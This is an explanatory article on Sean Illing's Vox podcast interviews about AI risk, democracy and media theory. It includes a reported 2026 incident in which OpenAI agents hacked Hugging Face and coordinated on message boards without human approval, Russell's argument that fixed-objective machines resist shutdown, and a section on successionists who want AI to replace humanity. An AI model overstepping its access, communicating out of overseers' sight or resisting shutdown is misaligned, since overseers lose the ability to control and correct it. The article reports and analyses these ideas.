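# Sean Illing's interviews on AI risk and technology

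## Sean Illing, The Gray Area and The Paradox of Democracy

Sean Illing is an American journalist who hosts The Gray Area, an interview podcast on philosophy, politics and culture from the news and opinion website Vox. Between 2023 and 2026 he repeatedly discussed artificial intelligence on the show, including whether it could destroy or replace humanity, how it affects information and democratic politics, and what happens to human thought and purpose as machines take over more work. Illing is also a political theorist, and he had already set out a theory of media in *The Paradox of Democracy* (2022), a history of how new means of communication have both strengthened democracies and endangered them. He wrote the book with Zac Gershberg, who teaches journalism and media studies at Idaho State University.

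### From political theory to podcasting

Illing grew up in Biloxi, Mississippi. He worked as a paramedic in the US Air Force and later taught politics and philosophy, according to the biographical note to the digest of *The Paradox of Democracy* that he recorded for the Next Big Idea Club. He earned a doctorate at Louisiana State University and hoped to stay in teaching. "I didn't decide to leave academia," he told Bayou Brief, a Louisiana news site, in 2017; "academia decided it didn't need me." With no prospect of a permanent post, and with his wife's encouragement, he started a blog and sold freelance pieces. He then got a job at the online magazine Salon and later became the interviews writer at Vox, a job he attributes to his academic background.

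At Vox, Illing moved into audio as a host of the relaunched podcast Vox Conversations. He hosted on Mondays, the correspondent Jamil Smith hosted every other Thursday, and guest hosts filled the remaining weeks. In October 2022 the show became The Gray Area. Vox's trailer, *Introducing The Gray Area* (2022), includes the motto "Resist certainty, embrace ambiguity," which suits a former philosophy teacher.

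Illing usually talks with one guest, often the author of a new book, for between thirty-five minutes and an hour. AI is one subject among many. Vox Media's *The Gray Area with Sean Illing*, the show's public listing, has twenty episodes between 13 March and 25 May 2026, and only two are mainly about AI. In one, the journalist Kelsey Piper discusses the state of the field, and in the other, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson discusses Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme to bring AI into warfare. The rest cover subjects such as awe, fatherhood, self-forgiveness and the Supreme Court. The show started with episodes on Mondays and Thursdays, and its general description later named only Monday. By March 2026 it was back to two a week, on Mondays and Fridays, with video versions on YouTube and Vox colleagues sometimes standing in as host. Each episode has a published description, which is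 good evidence of the topics but not of Illing's own words.

The guests repeatedly use three terms when they talk about AI. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes humans to go extinct or permanently lose control over the future. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as using software, over many steps instead of only answering questions.

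### Vox's ties to AI companies and funders

Listeners may want to know who pays for these interviews. In May 2024 Vox Media, then Vox's parent company, signed an agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The multiyear deal lets OpenAI train its models on Vox Media's archive, Axios reported in *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024). Vox Media also gained the use of OpenAI's technology for its own products, including a shopping assistant called The Strategist Gift Scout, according to OpenAI's *A content and product partnership with Vox Media*.

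Vox's disclosure rules only loosely cover this sort of tie. In its ethics policy, Vox (2026) promises to tell its audience when it writes about a company with which it has a current grant or investment relationship. A licensing contract seems to be neither. A broader clause covers disclosing conflicts of interest "when editorially appropriate", but its examples are personal, such as a journalist's family ties or investments. The description of the Piper episode, which is about the incentives driving AI labs, has no disclosure about OpenAI, though the audio may include one.

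Vox also takes philanthropic grants and says they do not affect its editorial independence. One went to Future Perfect, the Vox section that reports on AI risk and other global problems, not to Illing's podcast. InfluenceWatch, a watchdog site, reports that it was $200,000, given in August 2022 by the family foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. PBS News' *Media scion James Murdoch strikes deal to purchase New York magazine* reported that Murdoch's company Lupa Systems agreed in May 2026 to buy Vox, its podcast network and New York magazine, about half of the old Vox Media. Lupa Systems has since announced that the purchase is complete. Neither the grants nor the sale is evidence about what Illing asks or believes.

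### The argument of the book

In *The Paradox of Democracy*, Gershberg and Illing define democracy first as an open culture of communication, and only then as a set of institutions. A society is democratic when its members can speak, publish, assemble and try to persuade one another, and voting and lawmaking grow out of that. Most writers on democracy start from elections and the rule of law, a description Gershberg and Illing call narrow, though not wrong. The respect for minorities, independent courts and peaceful handover of power that people usually associate with democracy belong, in their account, to liberalism. Liberal democracy, which combines majority rule with protected rights for individuals and minorities, is therefore only one possible result of an open culture.

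If anyone may speak and the majority rules, power goes to whoever persuades the majority, and honest speakers have no built-in advantage over liars. Each new medium lets more people speak, or lets a speaker reach more people, and rewards a different style. Reformers and demagogues can both use it, but demagogues often do so sooner and with fewer scruples. Political institutions adapt slowly, so a period of disorder follows every large change in communications. The Paradox of Democracy concludes that disruption is the normal state of democracy, although people assume that stability is.

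Gershberg and Illing conclude that the tension between free speech and its abuse "can't be resolved or circumnavigated". A government could remove the danger by deciding who may speak and what they may say, but that would also remove what made the society democratic. The politicians who write such rules may also use them against their opponents. *Can the Information Age Handle Democracy?*, Arc Digital's review of the book, mentions an example from the early American republic. The Federalists used state power to try to silence Thomas Jefferson's supporters and were accused of tyranny. Jefferson then won office on a call for freedom, and soon began complaining about the scandal-mongering press. The review also contrasts the book's argument with the older "paradox of toleration". Liberals who appeal to that idea believe they can draw a clear line around intolerant views and keep them out of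 public debate, but Gershberg and Illing do not think such a line would hold. They compare democratic life to the task of Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must push a boulder up a hill for ever.

*The Paradox of Democracy* still defends democracy as the best form of politics because it lets people confront power. The book is much less hopeful about liberal democracy, and says its period of dominance is over. In his digest, Illing compares that period's norms, such as honouring election results, to fairy dust, which worked for as long as politicians and the public chose to believe in it.

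### Athens

The Paradox of Democracy takes its oldest and clearest case from Athens, where over two thousand years ago citizens met on a rocky hillside and any of them could address the assembly. They called this equal right to speak isegoria, a near synonym for democracy. Another word, parrhesia, meant the freedom to say anything one liked to anyone. For Gershberg and Illing, isegoria created the setting of democratic politics and parrhesia brought it to life. This openness had hard limits from the start. Women and slaves had no part in it, and citizens practised ostracism, a vote to send a man into exile.

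When a crowd listens to speeches and then votes, skilled speakers can gain power. Teachers known as sophists sold that skill, and Plato accused them of making weak or immoral arguments look strong. The trial of Plato's teacher, Socrates, illustrates this complaint. Socrates had used the city's freedom of speech to question its beliefs in public, and was tried for corruption before a jury of fellow citizens. He asked them to ignore his manner of speaking and attend to the truth, but they condemned him. Illing concludes that "persuasion, not truth, reigns supreme in a free and open society". On another occasion, speakers persuaded the assembly to vote to replace democracy with an oligarchy.

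That vote is one of the clearest examples of the paradox in history, since the Athenians used an open decision to abolish open decision-making. The larger claim in *The Paradox of Democracy*, that sophistry overwhelmed Athens and Rome and hastened their collapse, is harder to support. Athens also lost a long war to Sparta and later lost its independence to Macedon, so sophistry can have been only one cause among several.

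### Fascism, television and the theory of media

Gershberg and Illing tell a similar story about broadcasting. Cinema and radio created a mass culture that reached far more people than print had, and gave European fascists the platforms they needed. They treat fascism less as a form of government than as a way of getting power, a propaganda campaign that turns mass media against democracy. In Illing's telling, Benito Mussolini built his following through a Milan newspaper and open-air rallies, and in 1922 the mere prospect of a march on Rome frightened Italy's leaders into giving him the government. Adolf Hitler failed in his attempted coup in Munich, then used his treason trial to mock democracy before a national audience. Both episodes happened before radio had a mass audience in either country, so they are better evidence that fascism is spectacle than that a particular new technology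 made it possible.

Television is the stronger broadcasting example. It helped democracy by letting citizens see and hear their representatives directly. It also changed which politicians succeeded, favouring candidates with a brand, a good appearance and remarks short enough to broadcast. Illing uses cable news to show how television's format shapes what it broadcasts. A host introduces a topic, guests with opposing interests each try to steer the conversation their way, and the programme moves on after a few minutes. Fox News leans right and MSNBC leans left, but both follow this routine, which Illing considers a more important bias than their politics. The book's history leads up to Donald Trump, who played a successful businessman on television and then used that celebrity to win the Republican nomination. The Arc Digital reviewer highlights the book's use of "truthful hyperbole", a phrase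 from Trump's ghostwritten *The Art of the Deal*, to describe his method.

This way of reading politics comes from two writers. The Canadian writer Marshall McLuhan, who coined the phrase "the medium is the message", argued in *Understanding Media* (1964) that a medium changes people through its form, whatever its content. Neil Postman, an American critic, applied this idea to television in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), arguing that a medium built for entertainment turns news, religion, schooling and politics into entertainment too. He extended the criticism to good programmes, complaining that *Sesame Street* taught children to love school only if school resembled television.

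McLuhan and Postman were at the centre of Illing's 2022 conversation with Ezra Klein on Klein's podcast, according to the episode description, The New York Times' *The Mid-Century Media Theorists Who Saw What Was Coming*. Gershberg and Illing call media ecology, the study of how media, people and their surroundings shape one another, "the master political science". Klein and Illing discussed why Abraham Lincoln would probably never have won the presidency in the age of television, and how Twitter changes the way its users think. They also discussed "flood the zone", former Trump adviser Steve Bannon's strategy of putting out so much material that journalists and the public cannot sort the true from the false. Gershberg and Illing draw on McLuhan and Postman in asking what a medium rewards before asking whether a given message in it is accurate.

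### Objections to the book

Yotam Ophir, a communication scholar at the University at Buffalo, reviewed the book favourably in *Zac Gershberg and Sean Illing, The Paradox of Democracy* (Ophir, 2023), but expected resistance on two points. One is the book's definition of democracy, which treats open communication as enough even where liberal foundations are missing. He expected critics to reply that a democracy needs an elected government that represents the majority and protects minorities.

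Gershberg and Illing answer that these critics are describing liberal democracy and calling it democracy. Rozenshtein, Gershberg and Illing (2022) start from this distinction in *The Paradox of Democracy*, an episode of the Lawfare podcast. In WBUR's *The paradox*, a radio discussion from August 2022, Illing described the consequence: "Sometimes that openness leads to fascism and sometimes it leads to liberalism." The distinction explains how voters can choose an illiberal leader without anyone cancelling an election, but it does not settle every case. By Ophir's account, Gershberg and Illing think a democracy really dies when its leaders attack open communication, by harassing journalists or shutting down protest. Yet Illing's digest names Viktor Orbán's Hungary and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Turkey as examples of successful populism within "democracy-as-such", and both leaders put heavy pressure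 on the press. It is therefore unclear how long either country still counts as a democracy by Gershberg and Illing's own test.

Ophir's other worry is technological determinism, the belief that technology drives history and people mostly follow. The Paradox of Democracy relies on McLuhan, Postman and the economic historian Harold Innis, all of whom remain contentious among scholars. It sometimes sounds determinist, as in the claim that the direction a democracy takes "largely depends on its tools of communication". But the book's historical examples are good evidence against determinism. Newspapers spread revolutionary politics in both America and France, yet the young United States survived its vicious partisan press while France fell into the Terror. The introduction also leaves room for the choices that citizens and politicians make. The book's evidence supports the middle position Ophir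 suggests, that new media are at least disruptive, but it does not show that a medium determines the outcome of the disruption. Ophir would also like to see less attention to what media do to people and more to what people can do with media.

Arc Digital's reviewer argues that *The Paradox of Democracy* says almost nothing about the political economy of the media: who owns them, who pays for political messages, and why hundreds of billions of dollars are spent on swaying opinion. Illing does describe media as environments with "different economic and technological incentives", and the book's remedies include reviving local news and teaching citizens how media work and how persuasion operates on them. He also discussed the book with Margaret Sullivan, a media columnist who wrote a book on the decline of local journalism, in a conversation that Vox's *Best of* later reran on The Gray Area.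 The book's discussion of incentives and remedies only partly answers the criticism, because saying that cable news rewards conflict doesn't explain who profits from it. This gap matters more for social media, where, as Ophir points out, companies favour whatever holds attention and the supposedly open forum was never quite open.

AI plays no part in the argument Gershberg and Illing set out in their introduction, and none of the chapter titles refers to it. The book was in print by July 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, and the newest media it covers are social networks. Illing later discussed AI as a force in public communication on the podcast, including in an interview with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In 2017, Illing had recommended Harari's *Sapiens* to Bayou Brief as the one book everyone in Louisiana should read.

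## Interviews on whether AI could destroy or replace humanity

A year after *The Paradox of Democracy* came out, Illing interviewed the computer scientist Stuart Russell about whether AI companies should pause their work. Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and told a World Economic Forum podcast that he had worked on AI for about 48 years. He had signed the best-known appeal for a delay, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with large-scale risks. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly.

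### Stuart Russell on control

Illing and Russell talked about language models in general for about twenty minutes before they discussed the pause. Russell's public case for it is modest. In remarks that Sharma (2025) quotes, he said people had misread the letter as a ban on AI research, when its aim was to hold back more powerful models until regulation caught up. He said that "governments tend to move very slowly."

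By Air Mail's account, Russell has said since the 1990s that AI is both an opportunity and a threat, and that a fairly simple change in how people build it would reduce the risk. He explains the change in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Usually a designer gives a machine a fixed objective and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. But no designer can list everything people care about, and a very capable machine may sacrifice whatever the list leaves out. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it can't achieve its objective once it is off. None of this requires the machine to be conscious or hostile.

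Russell's alternative is a machine that is uncertain about what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence of it. Suppose an assistant is considering an action whose value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. If the assistant acts at once, the average value is +10, and if it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it proposes the action and waits, the owner will veto it whenever the value is negative, which is 40% of the time. In the other 60% of cases the owner gains 30 on average, so the average value of waiting is 0.6 × 30 = 18. The assistant therefore does best by letting the owner control the off switch, because the owner has information that it lacks.

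That advantage disappears if the machine becomes certain of what its owner wants, and it shrinks if the owner judges badly. Companies also don't build large language models to Russell's design. They train a network on vast amounts of text and then adjust its behaviour, without giving it any explicit uncertainty about human wishes. A six-month pause would have done little to change that, so it made sense mainly as time for governments to act.

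No leading lab stopped. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed another letter, asking the US government to support ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had made much the same argument at least four times since 2023, and the clearest difference this time was how many people heard it.

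### Tyler Austin Harper on extinction panics

Alarm can spread that widely even if the danger has not grown. Illing had discussed this problem two and a half years earlier with Tyler Austin Harper, then an assistant professor of environmental studies at Bates College, who researches the history of Western fears about human extinction. Vox released their episode, *A brief history of extinction panics* (2024), on 26 February, a month after the New York Times published Harper's essay on the subject.

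In *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, Harper (2024) argues that fears of extinction surge when science, technology and world politics change quickly, and fade as people get used to the changes. His main example is the 1920s. In his 1924 essay "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", Winston Churchill wondered whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day destroy a whole block of buildings. The novelist H. G. Wells and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, both socialists, were just as gloomy about the next war. Others feared machines. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, robots wipe out humanity. When the play opened in Tokyo in 1923, it alarmed Makoto Nishimura, a biology professor, so much that he set out to build benevolent robots.

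Harper calls these episodes elite panics, in which prominent people, anxious about their place in a changing society, conclude that humans are too selfish and violent to save themselves. He thinks this fatalism is itself dangerous, because nobody works to prevent an outcome they consider certain.

In his introduction to the edited transcript of *Are we in the middle of an extinction panic?*, Illing wrote that there were many reasons to worry about the present course, and asked how much worry was warranted and when it should become panic. He also wrote that people in the 1920s and 1930s were "rightly" terrified of machine technology and of the research that led to nuclear weapons. By writing "rightly", he conceded less to Harper than the episode's title suggests.

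In the interview, Harper said that Silicon Valley thinks about AI through science fiction, though he accepted that AI carries real risks. He also warned Illing about the term "existential risk". Scholars of the subject use it for anything that could cause extinction or stop humanity from reaching its full potential, for example by preventing it from settling space or creating digital minds. Someone who calls AI an existential risk may therefore have something much stranger in mind than human extinction. The warning is useful for reading surveys and manifestos, but it doesn't apply to Russell, who fears that people will lose control of machines on Earth.

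Illing then challenged the all-or-nothing terms of the debate, in which AI must bring either destruction or utopia, and asked Harper whether they surprised him. In his essay, Harper treats such certainty as a kind of comfort. If catastrophe is already settled, he writes, that "relieves us of the moral obligation to act".

### Do false alarms lower the odds?

Near the end of the essay, Harper says of foretelling doom that "we don't appear to be very good at it". That is good reason to think the latest prediction is probably wrong too, but not much reason to conclude that the danger from AI is small.

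If prominent people predict doom in every period of upheaval, whether or not the danger is real, then one more prediction is little evidence of danger, but discounting it doesn't make anyone safer. A reader who discounts every warning from a famous technologist still has to find out whether these machines could escape human control, and can't learn that from the 1920s.

The record is also too short to be reassuring. Harper names four periods of extinction fear: early nineteenth-century England, the 1920s, the Cold War, and the population scare of the 1960s and 1970s. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a probability from a few cases. If an event has not happened in *n* trials, the rule gives it a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) on the next. With four false alarms, that is one in six, or about 17%. The rule assumes near-total ignorance, so the result is not a forecast, but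 it falls between the 10% and 20% figures that Axios reported had frightened the public in September 2026.

Some of these alarms were justified. Harper himself says that Cold War fears rested on "all-too-real threats", and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan 21 years after Churchill's essay. Humanity survived these weapons, perhaps partly because people were frightened enough to act. Harper gives the example of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Armies did not use chemical weapons on European battlefields in the Second World War, though fear of retaliation probably mattered as much as the treaty. It is a mistake to count a warning as a false alarm if it helped to prevent a disaster. Nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species, so every generation will find that humanity has survived so far, however large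 the past risks were. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence from past survival.

Harper's history is more convincing on machines. People predicted in the 1920s, the 1960s and the 1980s that machines would replace human labour, and they were wrong each time because those machines couldn't do the work. Those limits give little guidance about systems that can write and operate software.

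Harper gives good reasons to distrust fear as evidence and to reject fatalism. He gives very little reason to lower one's estimate of the danger from AI, and he doesn't really ask readers to do so. He tells them to worry without panicking, and he wants well-funded government programmes and international cooperation that take AI seriously as an existential risk. He and Russell are close on policy but make different kinds of claims. Russell makes a conditional claim that if people build very capable machines with fixed objectives, they will lose control of them. Refuting it requires showing that the machines won't work that way or that people can correct them in time.

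### Julia Longoria on builders and believers

Illing's guest on 7 April 2025 was Julia Longoria, a Vox podcast host who had made *Good Robot*, a series about the people who build AI and the people who fear it. Illing opened the episode with his own view that change is coming and that few people have any say in it. His complaint is about power, and it holds even if AI turns out to be safe. The 2023 letter had similarly argued that society should not leave such decisions to unelected technology leaders.

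Longoria's subjects share a premise but disagree about what to do. In an episode of *Good Robot* that The TED AI Show rebroadcast, she describes OpenAI's scaling hypothesis, the idea that a network will keep becoming more capable as its size, data and computing power increase. She asks what would happen if scaling alone could produce something "more intelligent than any human who's ever lived". OpenAI saw that possibility as a reason to build such a system, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for over two decades, sees it as a reason to stop everyone from building one. He says in the same episode that "everyone will die" if anyone does so under present conditions.

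This shared premise helps explain why people who fear AI so often work at the companies making it. Anyone who thinks the technology is inevitable and enormously powerful has a motive to build it first, and to believe that others would handle it worse. Yudkowsky's certainty leaves almost no room for partial success, which puts it much closer than Russell's argument to what Harper calls panic.

### Kelsey Piper on agents and AI labs

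Kelsey Piper, who features in *Good Robot*, covered AI at Vox before moving to The Argument, a magazine built around political disagreement. She compares alignment to raising children. On The TED AI Show, she says a parent has to steer something without perfect control and "wouldn't even want to have perfect control", although it could go extremely badly. The comparison captures the difficulty of wanting something to be both capable and well behaved. But it makes the engineers' position look better than it is, because a child is born with human feelings and grows up among people who can recognise when something is wrong.

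Piper was Illing's guest on 27 March 2026, in an episode called "A brief update on the AI apocalypse". The only written record of this interview and the next two on AI is each episode's description, so the guests' other work is a better source for their arguments. According to Vox Media's description, Illing and Piper discussed why agents differ from earlier chatbots and why the debate is stuck in "total panic or total shrug". The fear in the description is of "powerful systems sliding into everything before we're ready", which does not require Terminator-style robots.

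After a chatbot answers, nothing happens until someone reads the answer and decides what to do. An agent makes that decision itself after every step, perhaps hundreds of times, and the user may see only the end of the process. In his own interview with Illing, Harari uses the word "agent" to make a broader point, that AI can make decisions and earlier technologies could not.

Piper explained the basic problem of alignment in a 2018 article for Vox. AI systems pursue the goal their makers specified, which may differ from the one the makers intended. A badly specified goal leads a chatbot to give a bad answer, but it can lead an agent to delete files, spend money or get round a restriction before anyone checks.

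Commercial competition makes it harder for labs to check their models for danger. A lab that spends an extra six months testing a model may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't, and each can justify moving quickly on the grounds that a rival would be more reckless. Companies can also keep their own staff's doubts private. In May 2024 Piper reported for Vox that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and risking equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after her reporting. The practice meant that former employees' silence was poor evidence that OpenAI's models were safe, though it didn't prove that they were dangerous.

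Events in the summer of 2026 closely matched the worry about agents. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it then emerged that many agents inside OpenAI were doing things nobody had approved. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes a discussion of the affair between Ezra Klein and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. The agents had set up message boards and posted hundreds of thousands of messages, and Klein observed that they had never asked a human whether this was wanted. The affair is strong evidence that agents can coordinate outside their makers' view, but weaker evidence that they could cause extinction, which would require them to keep control against people trying to take it back.

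That last step is much harder to quantify. A week after talking to Illing, Piper discussed it on another podcast. The show notes for that episode, *Kelsey Piper on Whether AI Will Kill Us All* (2026), refer listeners to a 2022 long-run forecasting tournament on existential risks. The median specialist in AI risk there gave about a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions, gave about 0.4%. Both estimates are far below the odds in the headlines of 2026. But both groups also thought AI was unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, so their low estimates partly reflect an expectation of slower progress.

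### Katrina Manson on the human in the loop

Armies have already adopted AI in the gradual way that the Piper episode describes. On 20 April 2026 Illing talked to Katrina Manson, whose book *Project Maven* is about the Pentagon's AI programme. The programme began in April 2017, according to Tech Policy Press's interview with her. She told The Wire China that its founding memo covered only the use of AI to help analyse drone video, which the United States was then collecting in enormous quantities. The programme's software is now part of every US military command. According to Lawfare's review of the book, the software reportedly supported both the war against Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president in the first half of 2026.

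The central figure in Manson's account is Drew Cukor, a Marine Corps colonel. According to Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Cukor thinks the problem with war has always been the humans, who tire, work inefficiently and die. Machines can search video faster than a tired analyst, but it is harder to say what a "human in the loop" does once the machine has made its suggestion. Illing's episode also covers this question, according to its description.

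The phrase means that a person must approve an action before the system takes it. American policy doesn't require this. The Pentagon's rule asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves commanders a lot of discretion. GZERO Media (2026) reports in its introduction to another interview with Manson that operators increasingly click "accept" without being able to see what the machine is surfacing or why. Algorithms trained in one environment also fail in another, so approval matters most where the operator has the least reason to trust the suggestion.

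In Russell's example of the assistant and its owner, waiting for approval was worth 18 and acting alone was worth 10. Waiting was worth more only because the owner could tell a good action from a bad one. If the owner approves everything, the value falls back to 10. The person is still in the loop and takes the blame if something goes wrong, but adds nothing to the decision. Removing that person may then look like a small step. Tests of fully autonomous weapons are already under way, according to Bateman and Manson (2026) in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast.

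None of this requires a machine with its own goals, and it falls far short of human extinction. But it weakens one common reply to Russell, that people will keep the final say. People still formally have the final say in Maven, but speed and volume have made it harder to exercise.

### Sigal Samuel on AI successionism

Russell, Piper and Manson all assume that people should stay in charge. In June 2026 Illing talked to the Vox writer Sigal Samuel about AI successionism, the opposing view that AI is humanity's rightful successor and that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace us. Vox's *The people who want AI to replace us*, the published description of the episode, says the movement draws on old religious ideas of salvation and transcendence, and calls AI a dangerous thing to worship. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and another of Illing's guests, also objects to treating AI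 as a god.

Samuel makes her own argument in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, published by Vox on 28 May 2026. She begins at an invitation-only symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take humanity's place. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, protested that AI could just be a tool for human flourishing. The organiser, Dan Faggella, replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Samuel wants a new humanism to answer the successionists, who want AI to replace humanity, before they win.

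Some well-known technologists have held versions of the view. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Google co-founder Larry Page called superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness from it as "speciesist". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and reward), said in 2023 that AI might displace us from existence and that "we should not resist succession".

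Successionists can accept almost all of Russell's forecast and disagree only about whether the outcome is bad. They reasonably suggest that an artificial mind might matter morally as much as a human one, or more, but that wouldn't mean it should replace humans. Parents don't lose their claim to live by having a gifted child. The argument also works only if the successors are conscious, which greater intelligence doesn't establish. If they had no experiences, nobody would be left to enjoy what humanity had given up. Harper's point about definitions also matters here. If failing to create digital minds counts as an existential catastrophe, then a ban on advanced AI could count as one too, and people who want to save humanity and people who want to replace it can use the same vocabulary.

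Successionism has less support in the industry than the symposium might suggest. The writer Jasmine Sun, whom Qureshi quotes in a podcast summary from June 2026, met a man at a conference workshop who worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge after superintelligence arrives. She doesn't think most people in AI labs agree with him, but she thinks such views make progress on safety policy harder. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly took the opposite position in May 2026. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, quotes him as saying that the company wants to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them", and interprets the statement as an attempt to calm a public alarmed by layoffs.

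## Interviews on AI, information and democracy

Altman called AI a tool, a word rejected by Yuval Noah Harari, a historian who teaches at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Harari first appeared on The Gray Area on 3 November 2022, weeks before ChatGPT came out. That conversation touched on threats to democracy and the future of AI, according to Vox's episode description. He returned on 16 September 2024 to discuss *Nexus* (2024), his history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI.

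### Yuval Noah Harari on information and democracy

Illing did not think that more information and openness had made the world more truthful, although people in the internet age have tended to assume they would. Harari answers that people misunderstood what information does. It connects people, and it can do so whether or not it is true. A scripture, a national myth or a currency lets millions of strangers cooperate. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Harari for the magazine Noema, Gardels says the premise of all Harari's work is the same idea, that humans stand apart because they tell stories that people believe and that bind them together.

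Fiction has an advantage over truth because the truth is often complicated and hard to establish, while a storyteller can make a fiction as simple and flattering as the audience likes. One of Harari's examples in *Nexus* is printing. Printers spread *The Hammer of the Witches*, a fifteenth-century manual for finding and killing witches, which reached far more readers than Copernicus's book on the motion of the planets. People usually credit printing with the rise of science, but in Harari's account, science advanced because scholars built institutions that rewarded people for exposing mistakes.

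He calls such institutions self-correcting mechanisms, and they are central to his view of democracy. In a dictatorship, information flows to one centre, which hardly anyone can safely contradict. A democracy is a conversation among many people, with elections, courts, universities and a free press to find errors, including the government's own. The conversation also needs technology. Ancient democracies were no bigger than a city because citizens had to be able to hear one another, and Harari argues that democracy on a national scale became possible only with newspapers and the media that followed them. If he is right, a large change in information technology destabilises democracy.

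Harari argues that AI is a larger change than earlier technologies because it can make decisions and produce ideas. A printing press can't write a book or choose which book to print. AI, in his broad sense of the word, is therefore an agent that joins the network. His main example in *Nexus* is Myanmar in 2016 and 2017. Facebook wanted people to spend more time on the site. Its algorithms detected that outrage had that effect and promoted posts that stirred up hatred of the Rohingya minority. People wrote the posts, but software selected which ones millions of others saw, as an editor would. The example only partly supports Harari, because Facebook's managers chose the goal and Myanmar's military ran its own propaganda accounts.

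Illing pressed Harari on whether democracy can survive AI. Harari does not promise that it will, but he denies that technology determines the outcome. He argues in *Nexus* that if democracies collapse, it will probably be because people failed to regulate AI. He would ban AIs from posing as humans, though they could still give medical advice or join a discussion if they identified themselves as AIs. He compares the ban to laws against counterfeit money, which exist because money stops working once people can't trust it. He would also make companies liable for what their algorithms promote, rather than for what their users post. Since nobody can list the dangers in advance, he wants institutions capable of responding to problems as they appear.

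The ban would be hard to enforce. Platforms would have to check that their accounts belong to people, which would burden dissidents and others with good reasons to stay anonymous. The ban would also do nothing about a very persuasive chatbot that openly identifies itself as one.

### Is AI one more new medium?

Harari and Illing start from similar ideas, since *The Paradox of Democracy* also treats communication as more fundamental than institutions and holds that truth has no built-in advantage. They disagree about independent courts, which Gershberg and Illing consider part of liberalism and Harari considers essential to democracy.

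That difference matters in a forum where programs write most of the messages. Such a forum might still let people speak openly and so pass Gershberg and Illing's test. Harari would ask whether citizens can still discover and reverse their mistakes. His test is more useful here because it could detect a failure that leaves everyone's right to speak intact.

Much of what AI does to politics still fits the book's pattern. A candidate who uses a chatbot to write a thousand versions of a leaflet is doing what pamphleteers did, only faster. Recommendation algorithms also fit reasonably well, since they reward some kinds of speech over others.

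The book's argument fits badly when the speaker is a machine. In the book's cases, from the Athenian assembly to Twitter, the persuader is a person others can answer, vote out or, in Athens, exile. A chatbot could talk to a million voters privately and make a different case to each, leaving opponents no public speech to answer.

This also weakens the paradox in one respect, because isegoria was a right of citizens and a ban on programs that pose as people takes it from no one. Gershberg and Illing's objection to limits on speech would apply again if officials decided which machine-written arguments the public could read.

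### Flooding the zone

Illing wrote about misinformation years before chatbots became popular. In a Vox piece from October 2019, which Low reposted as *How Propaganda Works In the Digital Age* (2019), he reported that the old picture of propaganda, in which a state imposes one message, made little sense in a fragmented media environment. The newer kind spreads conspiracy theories and misleading spin to undermine the idea of truth.

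He developed this into an essay for Vox in early 2020, and updated it after the Senate acquitted Donald Trump in his first impeachment trial. AlterNet's *‘An age of manufactured nihilism’* (2020) linked the essay to information overload, a term in use since at least 1964, but Illing was describing a more deliberate tactic. Steve Bannon had reportedly said in 2018 that the media were the real opposition and the way to deal with them was to "flood the zone with shit". Illing credits Vladimir Putin's Russia with pioneering the method. Peter Pomerantsev, who wrote a book on Russian propaganda, had told him its aim was to convince people that "the truth is unknowable" and that they should follow a strong leader.

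The method works because people can make claims faster than anyone can check them. If a newsroom can check 20 claims a day and politicians make 200 doubtful ones, 180 go unchecked. Nobody has to believe any particular claim for this to work. Readers see many conflicting stories and few settled ones, and some stop trying to find out what happened. Illing calls the result "manufactured nihilism". People then either tune out or side with their political tribe, since persuasion seems pointless.

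Journalists can make this worse in their normal work, because debunking a claim requires repeating it, and psychologists have found that repetition makes a false claim seem more plausible. Illing's example is Uranium One, a now-debunked story about Hillary Clinton that Bannon fed to the New York Times. In Illing's reading, Bannon only needed a respectable paper to cover the story, which left Clinton under suspicion of corruption whether or not the public believed it. Illing cites research by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler showing that repeated fact-checking makes people's beliefs more accurate, but he replies that the amount of news makes any one story less important, including a true one.

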